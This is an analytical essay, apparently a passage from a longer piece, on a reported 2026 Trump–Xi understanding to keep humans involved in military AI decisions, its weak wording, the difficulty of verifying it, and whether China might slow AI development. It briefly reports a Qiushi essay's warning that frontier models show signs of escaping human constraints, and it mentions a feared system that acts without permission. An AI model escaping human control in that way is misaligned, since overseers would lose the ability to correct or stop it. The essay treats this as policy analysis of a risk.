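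Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The article also reports that he said the same day that he opposed strong regulations to "control and suppress" the technology and would not allow them. Even undefined guardrails were a small change from his position in September, when he wrote that the country needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president.

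Bessent was more specific on CNBC the next day. He said both presidents wanted humans to "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and did not want AI to be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Lawder and Chiacu report that he counted this among the main achievements of the trip.

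Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua's longer Korean-language account adds that Trump proposed closer cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Neither account mentions military AI.

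This omission doesn't mean Bessent invented the understanding, since governments choose what to include in these accounts. Xi could easily have agreed in conversation to a sentence about human involvement, because it fits his public position. But an oral understanding that only one side has described is a weak basis for restricting what military commanders may do.

### The statement of 2024

Xi had made a narrower commitment on 16 November 2024, when he and President Joe Biden met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Biden's government had already adopted that policy for American weapons in 2022, so China's commitment was the new development.

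| | Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Trump and Xi, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Use of nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions" or only "major" operations, depending on the sentence |
| Role of humans | "Control" | Being "involved" |
| American source | Written White House account | Bessent's television interview |
| Chinese account | Repeats the commitment | Mentions human control of AI in general, not military use |
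| Means of checking | None | None announced |

The 2026 understanding covers far more decisions than the 2024 statement but sets a weaker standard for the human role, involvement rather than control. A person who controls a decision can refuse it. A person can be involved just by typing the question that starts the process, by approving a list of 500 targets in the time it takes to read ten, or by ordering an attack in the morning and letting software choose every target that afternoon.

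"Major" is just as loose. Both navies have a practical reason to want a qualifier like this, because warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and a sailor who had to approve each shot would often be too late. A ban on every military decision made without a human would rule out those guns. But a qualifier that exempts them could also exempt an unmanned boat that fires on a patrol vessel near Taiwan, since one boat shooting at another isn't a major operation, even though it could start one. Bessent's last version is looser still, because it applies only to launching an operation, not to anything that happens afterwards.

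Both armed forces could probably comply without changing anything. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is at least as demanding as human involvement. China told United Nations negotiators in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. Among other things, a weapon had to operate without human control for its entire task and be impossible to switch off.

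### Checking for a human

Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Nobody has announced inspections, an exchange of data or even a committee to hear complaints.

Human approval of strikes would be very hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a human's approval may be physically identical to one that doesn't. The difference can be a software setting that an army could change overnight. The strikes would also look the same from the outside. Records of who approved each strike would help, but armies won't show them to their rivals during a war, and could forge them.

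The 2024 statement had no inspectors either, but that mattered less because no president wants a computer to decide whether to begin a nuclear war, so neither country has much temptation to cheat. With conventional weapons, removing the human can win battles. A drone that needs permission to fire is useless if an enemy jams its radio link, while one that can choose its own target keeps fighting. Each side would therefore be most tempted to break the understanding once a war had started.

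A promise that nobody can verify may still have some value. In November 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The declaration was not binding, but two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles and allowed each side to inspect the other's bases. Gorbachev's wish to cut military spending probably contributed more to the treaty than the declaration did, but the declaration gave officials on both sides agreed wording to build on. Bessent's wording could serve the same purpose if China ever put it in writing.

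### Why it isn't a slowdown

The understanding limits the military use of AI but not its development, so both countries could comply fully even if their laboratories trained new models twice as fast as before.

A rule about what commanders may permit also won't stop the kind of system Coxon and Hubinger fear, one that acts without anyone's permission. At most, such a system would have fewer weapons to start with if the military keeps people involved.

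Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Michael and Stanley could have said the same, and they could welcome the agreement without giving up any part of their case.

### Whether China would ever slow down

Stanley's argument assumes that China will keep developing AI. Xi's calls for human control are weak evidence against this, because China has used the same language before. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for ensuring that AI "always remains under human control", and Chinese companies spent the next three years building more capable models as fast as they could. The headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasts Xi urging safeguards with Trump resisting curbs. On 28 September,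 however, Beijing described the new dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, in the paraphrase of Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

An essay published in November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, is better evidence of a change. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

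Two months earlier, China's foreign ministry had called the American discussion "fear-mongering". The party uses *Qiushi* to tell its officials how to think about policy. An essay there isn't a government decision, but the journal would be unlikely to print such a warning if the leadership considered the subject foolish, so at least some important people in Beijing probably take the danger seriously.

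Chinese officials could take the danger seriously and still not slow down. They can reason about American companies as people at Anthropic do about their rivals, and conclude that if they stopped, someone less careful would do the work. They also worry that China is behind. In the illustrative race between the two countries, slowing down alone was worthwhile only when the estimated risk was very high.

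China has the means to slow its AI companies. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. On 3 November its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Standards that applied during training could delay new models, but officials presented them as safety rules and said nothing to suggest that delay was the aim.

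China's refusals may not be permanent, since it has rejected an idea about AI and nuclear weapons in one forum and accepted part of it in another soon afterwards. In September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a document on military AI at a conference in Seoul, including a passage on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. China attended but didn't sign. Two months later, Xi accepted the nuclear point in a direct agreement with Biden. He gave up very little by doing so, and a slowdown in AI would be a much larger concession, so the episode doesn't show what China would want in return for one.

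The evidence therefore undermines the claim that China would never slow down, but Stanley's argument doesn't depend on that claim. He objected to the United States slowing down alone, and that objection requires only a belief that China wouldn't follow voluntarily. Nothing Xi said in Washington or Shenzhen suggests that it would. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Chips were still in dispute, and neither government had proposed a slowdown.
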